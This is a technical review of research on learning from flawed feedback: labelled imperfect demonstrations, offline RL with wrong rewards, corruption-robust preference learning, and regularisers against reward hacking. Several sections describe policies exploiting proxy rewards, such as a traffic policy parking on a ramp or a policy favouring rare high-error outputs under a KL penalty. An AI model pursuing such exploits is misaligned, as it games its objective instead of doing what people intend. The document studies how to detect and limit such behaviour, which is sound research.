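A developer with ten good demonstrations and fifty bad ones could discard the bad ones. Poole and Lee tested this in an appendix, and on four of the five tasks the clone trained on the good ones alone had lower misalignment than ReCOIL with FMR. The difference was trivial on SlowSwim, where both were almost perfect. On SlowWalk the clone was much better on both measures, and on PathBB it reached the goal in 85% of episodes, compared with 71% for ReCOIL with FMR.

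IQ-Learn showed the same pattern when trained on only the ten expert demonstrations, with a success rate of 0.883 and a misalignment of 0.076 on PathBB. ReCOIL with FMR needed 25 expert demonstrations and 50 labelled imperfect ones to do about as well (0.880 and 0.073). On this task, adding the imperfect demonstrations worsened performance more than the labels improved it.

PathM is the exception: cloning ten demonstrations there led to a misalignment of 0.167, eight times that of ReCOIL with FMR. Poole and Lee attribute the difference to the overlap between the good and imperfect data. Most of the imperfect demonstrations cross the middle of the arena, where the PathM route runs, so they include many situations near that route, some of which have the agent turning back towards it. The labels then mark which parts are useful. On PathBB, the same demonstrations contain dozens of ways to cross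 the middle but very few ways to reach the bottom. A −1 label makes crossing less likely, but few demonstrations show what to do instead.

In the appendix, Poole and Lee did not run ReCOIL on the expert data alone, so each comparison changes the algorithm as well as the data. Even so, FMR's benefit is narrower than the main results suggest. It reliably reduces the damage from mixing in bad demonstrations, but the labelled mixture clearly beat a small clean dataset only on PathM.

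### How many labels, and how strong

Most of the benefit came from the negative labels. When Poole and Lee removed the positive labels from the navigation data, success on PathM with ten expert demonstrations fell from 0.947 to 0.933, and misalignment fell from 0.020 to 0.007. On PathBB, both rose slightly, success to 0.746 and misalignment to 0.134. Positive labels probably add little because the imitation loss already raises the probability of every recorded action, whereas negative labels counteract that effect.

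Poole and Lee tested how many labels the method needs by removing all labels from randomly chosen imperfect demonstrations in the setting with 50 expert demonstrations. On the navigation tasks, labelling half of the imperfect demonstrations gave slightly worse results than labelling all of them, and labelling a fifth was barely better than labelling none. SlowHop showed a similar decline, while SlowSwim and SlowWalk were unaffected. Random removal is a harsh test because the agent learns to imitate bad demonstrations that have no labels. Poole and Lee did not test whether labelling only the moments when a demonstration goes wrong would reduce the number of labels needed.

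They also varied α and β on PathBB with ten expert demonstrations, in separate experiments. Because only the product α log β affects the loss, the two sets of results belong on one scale:

| Feedback strength, α log β | Setting | Success | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ReCOIL alone | 0.592 | 0.237 |
| 0.23 | α = 0.1, β = 10 | 0.506 | 0.209 |
| 0.41 | α = 1, β = 1.5 | 0.592 | 0.134 |
| 2.30 | α = 1, β = 10 (default) | 0.708 | 0.097 |
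| 4.61 | α = 1, β = 100 | 0.702 | 0.191 |
| 6.91 | α = 1, β = 1,000 | 0.709 | 0.098 |
| 23.0 | α = 10, β = 10 | 0.672 | 0.092 |
| 230 | α = 100, β = 10 | 0.510 | 0.074 |

Misalignment doubles at a feedback strength of 4.61 and then returns to its earlier value. Feedback strength is very unlikely to be the cause, so the jump is probably chance variation between training runs. If so, differences in misalignment of less than about 0.1 on PathBB are unreliable even with five seeds. That includes the difference between ReCOIL with FMR and the expert-only clone, although the clone's higher success rate is harder to attribute to chance.

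At the highest strength, the agent rarely enters hazards but reaches the goal in only half of its episodes. Judging by hazard entries, the policy satisfies the labels better here than at any other setting, but it does the task badly. This is the closest the experiments come to overoptimisation.

Poole and Lee chose their settings by running trained policies in the simulator. A developer with only a fixed dataset could not do that and would have to guess the regularisation strength from the data.

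### Labels that match the measure

None of these experiments tests whether FMR resists feedback exploitation. In the three speed tasks, a program produces the labels from the same cost that Poole and Lee use to measure misalignment. A policy that avoids the −1 labels therefore has low misalignment, and it has no difference between the feedback and the intention to exploit. The navigation labels came from a person, but they reward following a route that avoids the hazards, and misalignment counts steps in hazards. The labels and the misalignment measure could disagree in borderline cases, but they do not favour opposite behaviour.

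A test of exploitation would need labels that favour something harmful. For example, the reviewers on SlowHop might see only how far the hopper travelled and give a 1 to long, fast jumps that break the speed limit. Researchers could then raise α to measure how quickly the policy follows the bad labels and how much the expert demonstrations limit this. Random labelling errors and disagreements between reviewers also remain untested. No independent replication of FMR appears to have been published by early October 2026, about three months after the paper.

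### Critiques instead of single numbers

A method published in the same month uses imperfect demonstrations differently, and it never did worse on average than cloning the expert data alone. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that describes every recorded step in a short text, covering how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good, and how the movement should change. They then fine-tuned a small language model to predict the text from the situation and the action.

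The policy itself imitates only the expert demonstrations, with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{BC}+\lambda\,\big[\ell(\pi)-\ell(\text{expert})\big]_+$$

Here ℓ measures how poorly the text written for the expert's action fits a given action, according to the language model. A negative bracket counts as zero, so the penalty disappears once the policy's actions fit the expert's texts as well, on average, as the expert's own actions do. This limits exploitation of the language model's errors, because the policy gains nothing from an average fit better than the expert's.

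Yang and colleagues tested the method on eight navigation, driving and manipulation tasks. It had a higher success rate than cloning the expert data when a robot arm put a lid on a box (80.4% against 54.8%), in a sweeping task (90.0% against 76.0%), and when the arm pushed two blocks into target zones (47.2% against 34.4%). On the other five tasks, the gains were between 0.4 and 3.2 percentage points, too small to mean much with five seeds. DemoDICE did slightly better on the lid task, at 82.0%, but succeeded only 3.6% of the time on the block task, which can be done well in several ways.

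The bad demonstrations help here because they teach the language model what a bad action looks like. When the researchers trained it on expert data alone, success with the lid was 59.2%, little better than cloning. FMR also learns from bad demonstrations, but it imitates them at the same time and relies on the labels to undo the harm.

The lid task also provides a limited test of wrong labels. The policy succeeded in 55.6% of attempts when the researchers shuffled the texts among the recorded steps, and in 55.2% when they used texts by OpenAI's o4-mini model, which agreed with the program on whether an action was good only 46% of the time. Both results are about the same as cloning, so the bad labels removed the benefit without making the policy worse than a clone. However, a diffusion policy, a network that produces an action by gradually removing noise, did worse than plain imitation when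 the language model had seen only expert data (56.0% against 64.8%). Shuffled texts also carry no consistent message, so texts that all praised the same harmful shortcut would be a more serious test.

Much of the advantage over a single score may come from the three-part content of the critiques. Reducing each text to one reward lowered success with the lid to 63.6%, but reducing it to three categories gave 82.0%, as good as full sentences. With the blocks, full sentences were better than categories, at 47.2% against 40.4%. Unlike FMR's −1, a critique that includes a direction of movement shows the agent what to do instead.

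Yang and colleagues also replaced the separate expert set with runs of positively labelled steps. In the sweeping task, when only 23% of the selected data came from experts, their method reached 72.0% and cloning reached 53.3%. When 84% came from experts, cloning did better, reaching 94.7% while their method reached 88.0%. As on PathBB, feedback added little once the demonstrations were good enough to copy.

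The texts depend on hand-written rules for each task. According to the paper's limitations section, these rules use privileged information about the simulator's state, and critiques may be less informative for movements such as walking, which are hard to describe in words. FMR's three speed tasks are of that kind, so neither paper shows which method would do better on the other's tasks.

### A reward for resembling people

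Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, come closer to testing what happens when a learner trains hard to raise a learned score. They started with agents already trained by reinforcement learning to play well, and tried to give them a human style of play using only ten recorded episodes. Without anyone judging behaviour, a reward model learned to score clips of human play above clips of the agent's play, and the agent then trained to raise its score. In their tests on simulated bodies, the "human" players were also trained agents, with different weights on staying healthy, moving forward and saving effort.

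Training on the reward model's score alone often destroyed the agent's ability to move. In one test with a running "cheetah", the human stand-in earned 105.3 under the environment's ordinary reward, and the trained agent earned 105.4 less. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to the agent losing skills it already had when its objective suddenly changed. Exploiting the reward model could produce the same result, and one cannot tell from the returns alone which explanation is correct.

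Their method, ALIGN-GAP, makes two changes. It subtracts the score that the original agent's actions would have received in the same situations, so that the reward concentrates on habits the agent has yet to learn. It also changes the objective gradually:

$$R=(1-\alpha(t))\,r_{\text{env}}+\alpha(t)\,R_{\text{calibrated}}$$

where α(t) rises from 0 to 1 during training and is unrelated to FMR's α. In the same cheetah test, the shortfall was only 0.9. Matching a total reward does not prove that the agent matched a style, so the researchers also ranked nine agents, including variants of their own method, by how close each came to the stand-in under the stand-in's own reward. ALIGN-GAP came first in 10 of 12 cases.

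The environment's reward has no weight by the end of training, so it cannot act as a lasting restraint like a penalty on divergence from a reference policy. The gradual change in weight still mattered, since removing it put the method between third and eighth in the rankings. ALIGN-GAP uses a small fixed set of human data, but the agent keeps practising in the simulator throughout training, so the method is not offline. The environment must also supply a trustworthy reward while the agent learns the new one.

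## Offline reinforcement learning with wrong rewards

Unlike ALIGN-GAP, offline algorithms can sometimes work without a trustworthy reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments that trained standard offline algorithms on stored data after replacing the rewards with useless or misleading ones. The resulting policies still did better than a behavioural clone on many datasets but much worse on others, depending mainly on how the data were collected.

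### Scores with the reward removed or reversed

The researchers replaced the reward on every recorded step with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They trained five algorithms on each version and on the original data, producing about 16,000 agents.

Part of the data came from D4RL, a public collection for testing offline learning. In two of its tasks, a hopper and a walker must move forward fast, and an episode ends if they fall. Episodes with a third body, the half-cheetah, always last 1,000 steps. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" data from many policies of varying quality, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of medium and expert policies. The table gives scores for ATAC, an algorithm with proven guarantees, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

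| Dataset | Clone | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker, expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

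The strangest result is in the first row, where the hopper was trained on the negated reward. The true reward favours staying upright and moving forward, so the negated reward penalises both, and the best policy under it would be to fall over at once. The trained policy instead stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, although episodes in the data averaged only 457. It also outscored the policy trained on the true reward.

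That last comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers deleted the recorded falls from the hopper and walker data whenever they used a wrong reward. To check the effect, they also deleted the falls while keeping the true reward. On data from a hopper that acted at random, this raised ATAC's score from 5.6 to 18.8, which accounts for much of the apparent advantage of the wrong rewards, whose scores ranged from 18.4 to 30.5. On the medium data, it raised the score only to 88.1, still a little below the scores with wrong rewards. The deletion also explains one apparent failure of the wrong rewards. CQL, another widely used algorithm, fell from 81.4 to 2.0 on the walker's medium data when the rewards were zero, but it scored only 2.1 with the true reward when the falls were deleted.

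A more serious problem is how Li and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings. For each dataset and wrong reward, they tried up to four settings that affect how cautious the algorithm is, ran the policies in the simulator, and kept the setting with the best true score. On the hopper's medium data, the value they kept for ATAC was 100 times larger with zero rewards than with negated ones. A developer who had only the wrong reward could not have chosen settings this way, so the table shows what the algorithms can do under favourable conditions.

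The other main group of tests used 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Each dataset had ten trajectories from a scripted policy and 100 from the same policy with noise added to its actions. In a peg-insertion task, the clone succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and between 83% and 92% with wrong rewards. In a drawer-opening task, the clone succeeded 88% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 72% of the time with the true reward and 35% with zero rewards.

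### Pessimism

Pessimism deals with overestimated actions, such as those at the junction described earlier, where the highest of 100 estimates averaged 2.5 instead of 0. A pessimistic learner might subtract 4 from any estimate not backed by data. The untested action with the highest estimate then scores about −1.5, so the learner takes the well-recorded action worth 1. Some algorithms subtract a penalty that shrinks as an action becomes more common in the data. ATAC trains its policy against value estimates that are as low as the data plausibly allow. A regularisation term that keeps the policy close to the one that produced the data is another form of pessimism.

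None of these methods was designed to cope with wrong rewards, and the usual theory assumes that the recorded rewards are right. Their robustness is a side effect of giving a low value to any point after which the data run out, and to the actions that lead there. The policy therefore avoids even an action that is common in the data if it tends to lead somewhere the data do not cover. Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct". A clone lacks it because it copies actions without regard to where they lead.

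### A grid with lava and a key

Li and colleagues show the mechanism in a grid of 25 squares. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward, and has 20 steps to reach a key while avoiding lava. The true reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other step. Once the agent has the key, it stays there without further penalty. The dataset contains 500 episodes, of which 100 follow the best route to the key and 400 all take the same route into the lava. Recording stops when the agent touches lava, but continues for the full 20 steps when it reaches the key.

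A clone that takes the most common action in each situation walks into the lava and earns −1.19. The pessimistic algorithm in this test, PEVI, works backwards from the last step and estimates the value of each action as

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\tilde r(s,a)+\hat V(s')-\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

where r̃ is the recorded reward, right or wrong, V̂(s′) is the estimated value of the next situation, n counts how often the data contain the action at that step, and β sets the size of the penalty. (This β is unrelated to FMR's.) An action that the data do not contain gets a fixed value lower than any return the agent could earn.

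Suppose that fixed value is −10, and ignore the penalty for now. With zero rewards, the route to the key is worth 0, since the data cover all 20 steps. The route into the lava is worth −10, because the data contain no action to take after reaching it. Negating the rewards gives −1 for the key and +1 for the lava, but the key route is then worth −0.92 and the lava route about −9. The agent goes to the key in both cases. In the experiment, PEVI earned 0.92, the best possible return, with the true reward and with all three wrong ones.

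The agent avoids the lava because unrecorded actions have a low value, not because of the penalty for rare actions. With β = 1, that penalty is 0.1 for an action recorded 100 times and 0.05 for one recorded 400 times, which slightly favours the lava. Li and colleagues note that the penalty was unnecessary because the grid has no randomness.

The agent can walk through the lava, and only the recording stops there. The choice to stop recording at the lava but not at the key contains information about the task, even without the rewards. The hopper data have the same property, because recording stops when the hopper falls. In the medium data, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. Li and colleagues call this length bias. They created it in Meta-World by marking success as the end of an episode, which the algorithm treats as staying at the goal forever. Without that change, they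 write, all trajectories would be equally long and the data would generally not favour good behaviour.

### The theorem

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even though nobody has given it a constraint:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi,\tilde r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le 0$$

The cost c is 1 for any pair of situation and action outside the data and 0 for any pair inside, and γ is the discount factor. Since the cost is never negative, the constraint means the policy must never produce a pair outside the data. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest recorded reward among those that satisfy the constraint.

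The proof uses every reward function that matches the labels inside the data and takes any value above some very low floor outside it. A pessimistic algorithm has to do well under all of these functions, including one that heavily penalises each step outside the data, and a policy that often left the data would fail under that one. Making the policy leave the data less often requires a lower floor, and halving the tolerated rate roughly doubles the penalty that the algorithm must allow for.

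Staying inside the data is useful only if the behaviour there is good, so the theorem needs a second condition, which Li and colleagues call positive data bias. Data have this bias if every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem under any of the wrong rewards is also close to the best policy under the true reward. If the data include everything an optimal policy does, the algorithm is pessimistic enough, and the data are positively biased, then the learned policy is nearly optimal and seldom leaves the data. The bias condition assumes much of this conclusion. The theorem adds that pessimism can keep a policy inside the data without relying on the reward.

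In the first red-light example, the operators drove on once in ten arrivals. A KL term would heavily penalise a switch to always driving on, but the constraint permits it because both actions are in the data. A pessimistic learner with a reward that favours driving on could therefore do so at every arrival. Li and colleagues make the same point about an expert who occasionally takes very bad actions. Imitation can work well on such data even though the data have no positive bias.

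The theorem implies that a policy trained only on safe situations will almost always remain in safe ones, whatever its reward, if the data allow it. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, the source of Poole and Lee's tasks. They deleted every step that had incurred a safety cost and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine datasets, while the best specialised algorithm for each dataset did so on seven. On the four tasks of moving in a circle, however, ATAC's cost was between 2.8 and 6 times the limit. The researchers suspect that these datasets make safe policies hard to learn, since other algorithms also struggled. Deleting unsafe steps is a good baseline for safety, but in practice it does not guarantee safety.

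### Broad data and badly biased data

A policy can stay within a varied dataset in more ways, so the reward has more influence over which behaviour it learns. In the table's hopper results, ATAC with the true reward scored 101.5 on the varied medium-replay data and 84.8 on the medium data. With the negated reward, it scored 48.1 on medium-replay and 91.5 on medium. Li and colleagues conclude that a diverse dataset can be harmful when nobody has a good reward for it, contrary to the usual advice to collect the most exploratory data possible.

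The half-cheetah data have no length bias because every episode has the same length, so the need to survive does not rule out any behaviour. On the medium data, training with wrong rewards gave roughly the same score as cloning. On the medium-expert data, where episode scores range from 0 to nearly 100, all three wrong rewards left ATAC more than 20 points below the clone. With the negated reward, this is feedback exploitation in the sense used here, since the policy used its freedom to pursue a bad score. The Decision Transformer, which imitates actions that led to a chosen total reward and does not maximise reward, scored between 78 and 81 on the same data whichever reward it was given.

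Biased data can also favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose that recording in the grid world had stopped at the key and continued through the lava. With the correct reward and −10 for unrecorded actions, the route to the key would be worth about −9 and the route through the lava −1.19, so the pessimistic agent would choose the lava. Li and colleagues warn of such cases but do not test one. They add that offline learning may reproduce social biases in its data, such as racial or gender bias, and that relabelling the data with a different reward will not easily correct them. A delivery company that discards the logs of slow deliveries would have a similar problem. If those logs contain most of the waiting at crossings, the agent has few examples of waiting to learn from, even with a reward that punishes running red lights.

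A developer therefore needs to know which way the data are biased before relying on this effect. Li and colleagues' estimate does not help much, because it requires a simulator and the true reward to measure the true performance of policies trained on the three wrong rewards. It is better suited to researchers choosing a benchmark. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the three wrong rewards for this purpose, on the grounds that a dataset on which they work well cannot show whether a method has learned anything from preferences. The effect may also help explain why reward models of very different accuracy led to similar policies in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*.

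### Correct labels for whole episodes

Li and colleagues describe offline learning as "doubly robust", meaning that it works if either the reward is correct or the data are positively biased. Recent theory qualifies the first half of that claim. Reviewers often judge a whole delivery and not each step, and Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how much data a pessimistic algorithm then needs. If the labels are honest scores for the total reward of an episode, its shortfall from the best policy is at most about

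$$H^2\sqrt{C/n}$$

where H is the number of steps in an episode and n is the number of episodes. C measures coverage, as the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a pair of situation and action and how often the data contain it. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the number of episodes needed for the same shortfall by 16. Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth with such labels. Preferences between whole episodes give the same dependence on length and coverage, with different constants.

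Some labels are perfectly accurate but nearly useless for learning a good policy. If an episode of H steps counts as a success only when every step succeeds, and the label records only whether the episode succeeded, any offline algorithm may need a number of episodes that grows as 2^H, or about a million for 20 steps. This is true even with good coverage and deterministic transitions. A reviewer who marks a delivery as good only if nothing went wrong gives this kind of label.

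### Labels altered on purpose

In the experiments above, every reward was wrong. Other research examines what a learner can guarantee when most labels are sound but someone has altered a limited share. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers a dataset of trajectory pairs, each with a preference label. An attacker inspects the whole dataset and changes up to a fraction ε of the pairs in any way, by reversing preferences or altering trajectories. The same model covers honest mistakes, including those all reviewers share, as long as they affect no more than that fraction.

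The method first fits a reward model to the labels that agree best with one another. With 1,000 pairs and ε = 5%, it fits the model to 950 pairs, leaves out the 50 that the fitted model explains worst, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Where the data do not cover everything, it then considers a range of reward models around the result and searches for a policy that does well under the least favourable one.

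How much the remaining corruption can cost depends on coverage. Yin and colleagues rank the usual assumptions by strength. The strongest is uniform coverage, in which the data include every pair of situation and action that any policy could reach. One of the weakest requires only the pairs that a single optimal policy would visit. Mandal and colleagues give bounds for uniform coverage and for two weaker conditions:

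| Coverage | How the bound grows with ε | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | almost in proportion to ε | almost halves the bound |
| Generalised coverage ratio | √ε | cuts it by 29% |
| Low relative condition number | ε^(1/4) for small ε | cuts it by 16% |

Coverage is harder to achieve with preferences than with ordinary rewards. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* that the learner estimates rewards from differences between trajectories, so the paired trajectories have to differ in every respect that matters. If the two delivery robots in each pair always drive at the same speed as each other, the comparisons cannot show how much reviewers care about speed, even if speed varies from pair to pair.

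These guarantees describe how damage grows, but they are weak for realistic amounts of corruption. The √ε bound of Mandal and colleagues is proportional to H²d^(3/2)√ε, where d is the number of features that determine the reward. For 20 steps and 10 features, with every unstated constant set to 1, the bound is smaller than the largest possible difference between two policies only if the attacker has changed fewer than one pair in 10,000. The method also needs ε as an input, and it assumes that both the reward and the way situations change are linear in known features, which does not hold for neural-network reward models. Nika and colleagues kept the linear model partly because they knew of no corruption-robust way to fit more general reward models to preferences.

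In their own paper, Nika and colleagues extend the results to several agents that each have their own preferences, such as vehicles sharing a road. The aim is then an equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, and the bounds limit how much an agent could still gain. With uniform coverage, the bound again grows almost in proportion to ε. It grows as √ε when the data cover only an equilibrium and each agent's departures from it. The algorithms for these two cases would take too long to run in practice, so they add a faster one, also with a √ε bound, for a looser kind of equilibrium.

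Broad coverage therefore helps when only a few labels have been altered, because varied comparisons let the correct labels outweigh the altered ones. It hurts when the whole reward is wrong, since there are then no correct labels, and a policy may do better with data that leave it few ways to follow the reward.

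## Traffic, epidemic and glucose control with a flawed reward

A flawed reward often works for familiar behaviour but fails for behaviour that its designers never imagined. Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern and use it to derive a regularisation term. They trained their policies online in simulators, so none of their tests used a fixed dataset.

### Average speed and commute time

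In one simulation, cars join a busy highway from a ramp. A policy drives a few of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The designer wants short commutes but rewards the average speed of all the cars. Average speed is a sensible proxy with ordinary drivers, since people arrive sooner when traffic moves faster. But a policy trained on it learns to park its car on the ramp. The highway traffic no longer slows down to let anyone in, so average speed rises while everyone behind the parked car waits indefinitely.

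Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy by how well it tracks the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour:

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho^{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-\tilde J_{\text{ref}}}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R-J_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma}\right]>0$$

R̃ is the proxy reward and R is the true reward. J̃_ref and J_ref are their averages over the reference policy's occupancy measure ρ^ref, and σ̃ and σ are their standard deviations. The formula is the ordinary correlation coefficient over the situations and actions the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

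Under this definition, the proxy and true rewards can differ by any amount in states the reference policy never reaches, such as a permanently blocked ramp. The negated rewards in the survival-instinct experiments do not count as proxies, because their correlation with the true reward is −1. A learned reward can qualify, since its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8 if its mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fifth of the true reward's variance there. This requires labels that record the true reward, because a learned reward can fit mistaken labels perfectly and still correlate poorly with what people want.

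The other tasks have the same structure. In an epidemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. In a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, the policy doses insulin, and the proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health. The reference policies for traffic, epidemic and glucose control are behavioural clones. The traffic clone is trained on data from the driving model, the epidemic clone on data from a mixture of real and hand-written lockdown strategies, and the glucose clone on data from a conventional insulin controller. A fourth task trains a small chatbot on a learned reward. In the fifth, a robot waters tomatoes in a toy grid and can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered to it.

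### How far the error can shift

The regularisation term comes from a short proof. Let Z̃ and Z be the proxy and true rewards in standard units, with the reference policy's average subtracted and the result divided by the standard deviation. Define the error as e = Z̃ − rZ. On the reference policy's behaviour, the error averages 0 and has a variance of 1 + r² − 2r², or 1 − r². The learner visits situations and actions with different frequencies, ρ^π, so its average error is

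$$\sum_{s,a}(\rho^\pi-\rho^{\text{ref}})\,e=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\rho^\pi-\rho^{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{\rho^{\text{ref}}}}\cdot\sqrt{\rho^{\text{ref}}}\,e\;\le\;\sqrt{\chi^2}\,\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Subtracting ρ^ref on the left makes no difference, because the error averages 0 under it. The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: a sum of products is never larger than the product of the two root sums of squares. One of those roots is the error's standard deviation under the reference policy. The other is the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

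$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\rho^\pi-\rho^{\text{ref}})^2}{\rho^{\text{ref}}}$$

Write Δ̃ and Δ for the learner's gains over the reference policy in proxy and true reward, each in standard deviations. Rearranging the inequality gives the theorem:

$$\Delta\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the learner has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. If the divergence is 1.25, the true reward has risen by at least 0.41 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.25 standard deviations.

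Maximising the right-hand side amounts to maximising

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The coefficient λ depends on how much the proxy reward varies under the reference policy (σ̃) and how strongly it correlates with the true reward there (r). It is 0.6σ̃ when r is 0.8 and 0.14σ̃ when r is 0.99. The developer can measure σ̃ but not r, because the true reward is hidden.

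Staying with the reference policy makes the bound zero, so a policy that truly maximises the bound cannot be worse than the reference policy, though it may be no better. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation below 1, some tasks have a policy that improves both rewards but none that raises the bound above zero. The divergence term also rules out any improvement that depends on behaviour the reference policy never shows, because the divergence is then infinite.

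Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten the bound by finding the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy. In standard units, their guarantee is

$$\Delta\;\ge\;r\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\tilde\Delta^2}$$

For the two examples above, the tighter bound gives 0.50 instead of 0.41 and −0.24 instead of −0.25. For any policy that improves the proxy, both bounds cross zero at the same divergence, so they certify the same policies as no worse than the reference. The tighter bound matters for choosing among those policies. Liu, Sun and Zheng report better worst-case returns than the original method in five environments, though their method optimises the worst case.

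### The price of a rare exploit

The proof produces a chi-squared divergence, while the usual penalty in training language models is KL. The two differ most on rare behaviour, because KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. Suppose the reference policy uses some exploit once in 10,000 decisions and the learner uses it half the time. The KL divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.0001) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9999), or about 3.9 nats. The chi-squared divergence is about 2,500, and the objective penalises its square root, which is 50. If the exploit were a hundred times rarer, the KL divergence would rise only to 6.2 nats, but chi-squared would reach 250,000.

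At a correlation of 0.8, the penalty on the first exploit is 0.6 × 50, or 30 standard deviations of proxy reward. An exploit that scored highly enough to outweigh this penalty would account for over a third of the proxy's variance on the reference policy's behaviour, even at one use in 10,000. The correlation could then be 0.8 only if the exploit's true reward were also above average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail much worse when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. The policy can then favour extremely rare outputs with enormous errors, yet still produce them so seldom that the KL divergence hardly changes.

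For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³ for any t above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs also gains at least 10 points, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With larger and larger errors, a policy can get any gain at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while its true performance is no better than the reference policy's. The theorem also covers KL divergence between occupancy measures.

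The chi-squared divergence moves in the opposite direction in this example, rising from 100,000 for the first policy to 100 million for the second. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the gain from errors is at most their standard deviation times the square root of the divergence, so the gain must shrink as the divergence does. This limit applies only if the errors have finite variance under the reference policy, which some heavy-tailed distributions lack.

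The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing under an ordinary KL penalty. They also looked for heavy tails in the scores that two open reward models for language models gave to tens of thousands of random and generated texts. Most sets of scores were roughly normally distributed, and one was ambiguous. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points, which is very little for a divergence of over 13 nats.

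Light-tailed errors are not enough to prevent overoptimisation either. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty eventually leads to arbitrarily good behaviour. But independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward is right on average at every level of quality, but errors occur only for outputs of middling quality. Selecting for ever higher scores then favours these middling outputs with large errors, so average quality returns to where it started. They suspect this kind of dependence explains why researchers have observed overoptimisation in language models whose reward models appear light-tailed.

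### Quantilizers

An older proposal, quantilization, limits the probability ratio directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) introduced it as an alternative to agents that maximise a score. Its inventor, Jessica Taylor, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, whose objective gives no weight to avoiding a crash. A q-quantilizer, as *When to use quantilization* defines it, ranks the actions of a base distribution by their expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, the delivery robot would rank the routes its operators might have driven and choose one from the best-scoring tenth, with probability proportional to how often the operators drove it.

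No route becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the operators. If the operators' driving causes hidden damage averaging 1 per delivery, and damage is never negative, the quantilizer's average is at most 10. In general, the quantilizer's expected damage is at most 1/q times the base policy's. A forum comment, *Explained simply quantilizers*, summarises Taylor's optimality theorem, which shows that no other method has a better guarantee if the developer knows only that the base policy's expected damage is bounded.

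A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.30 nats, from its base distribution and a chi-squared divergence of 9. The table shows how often a policy could use the one-in-10,000 exploit if its only constraint were a cap on one of these divergences, set at the quantilizer's value.

| Limit | Most the policy can use the exploit |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 2.30 nats | 32% of the time |
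| Chi-squared divergence of 9 | 3% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 0.1% |

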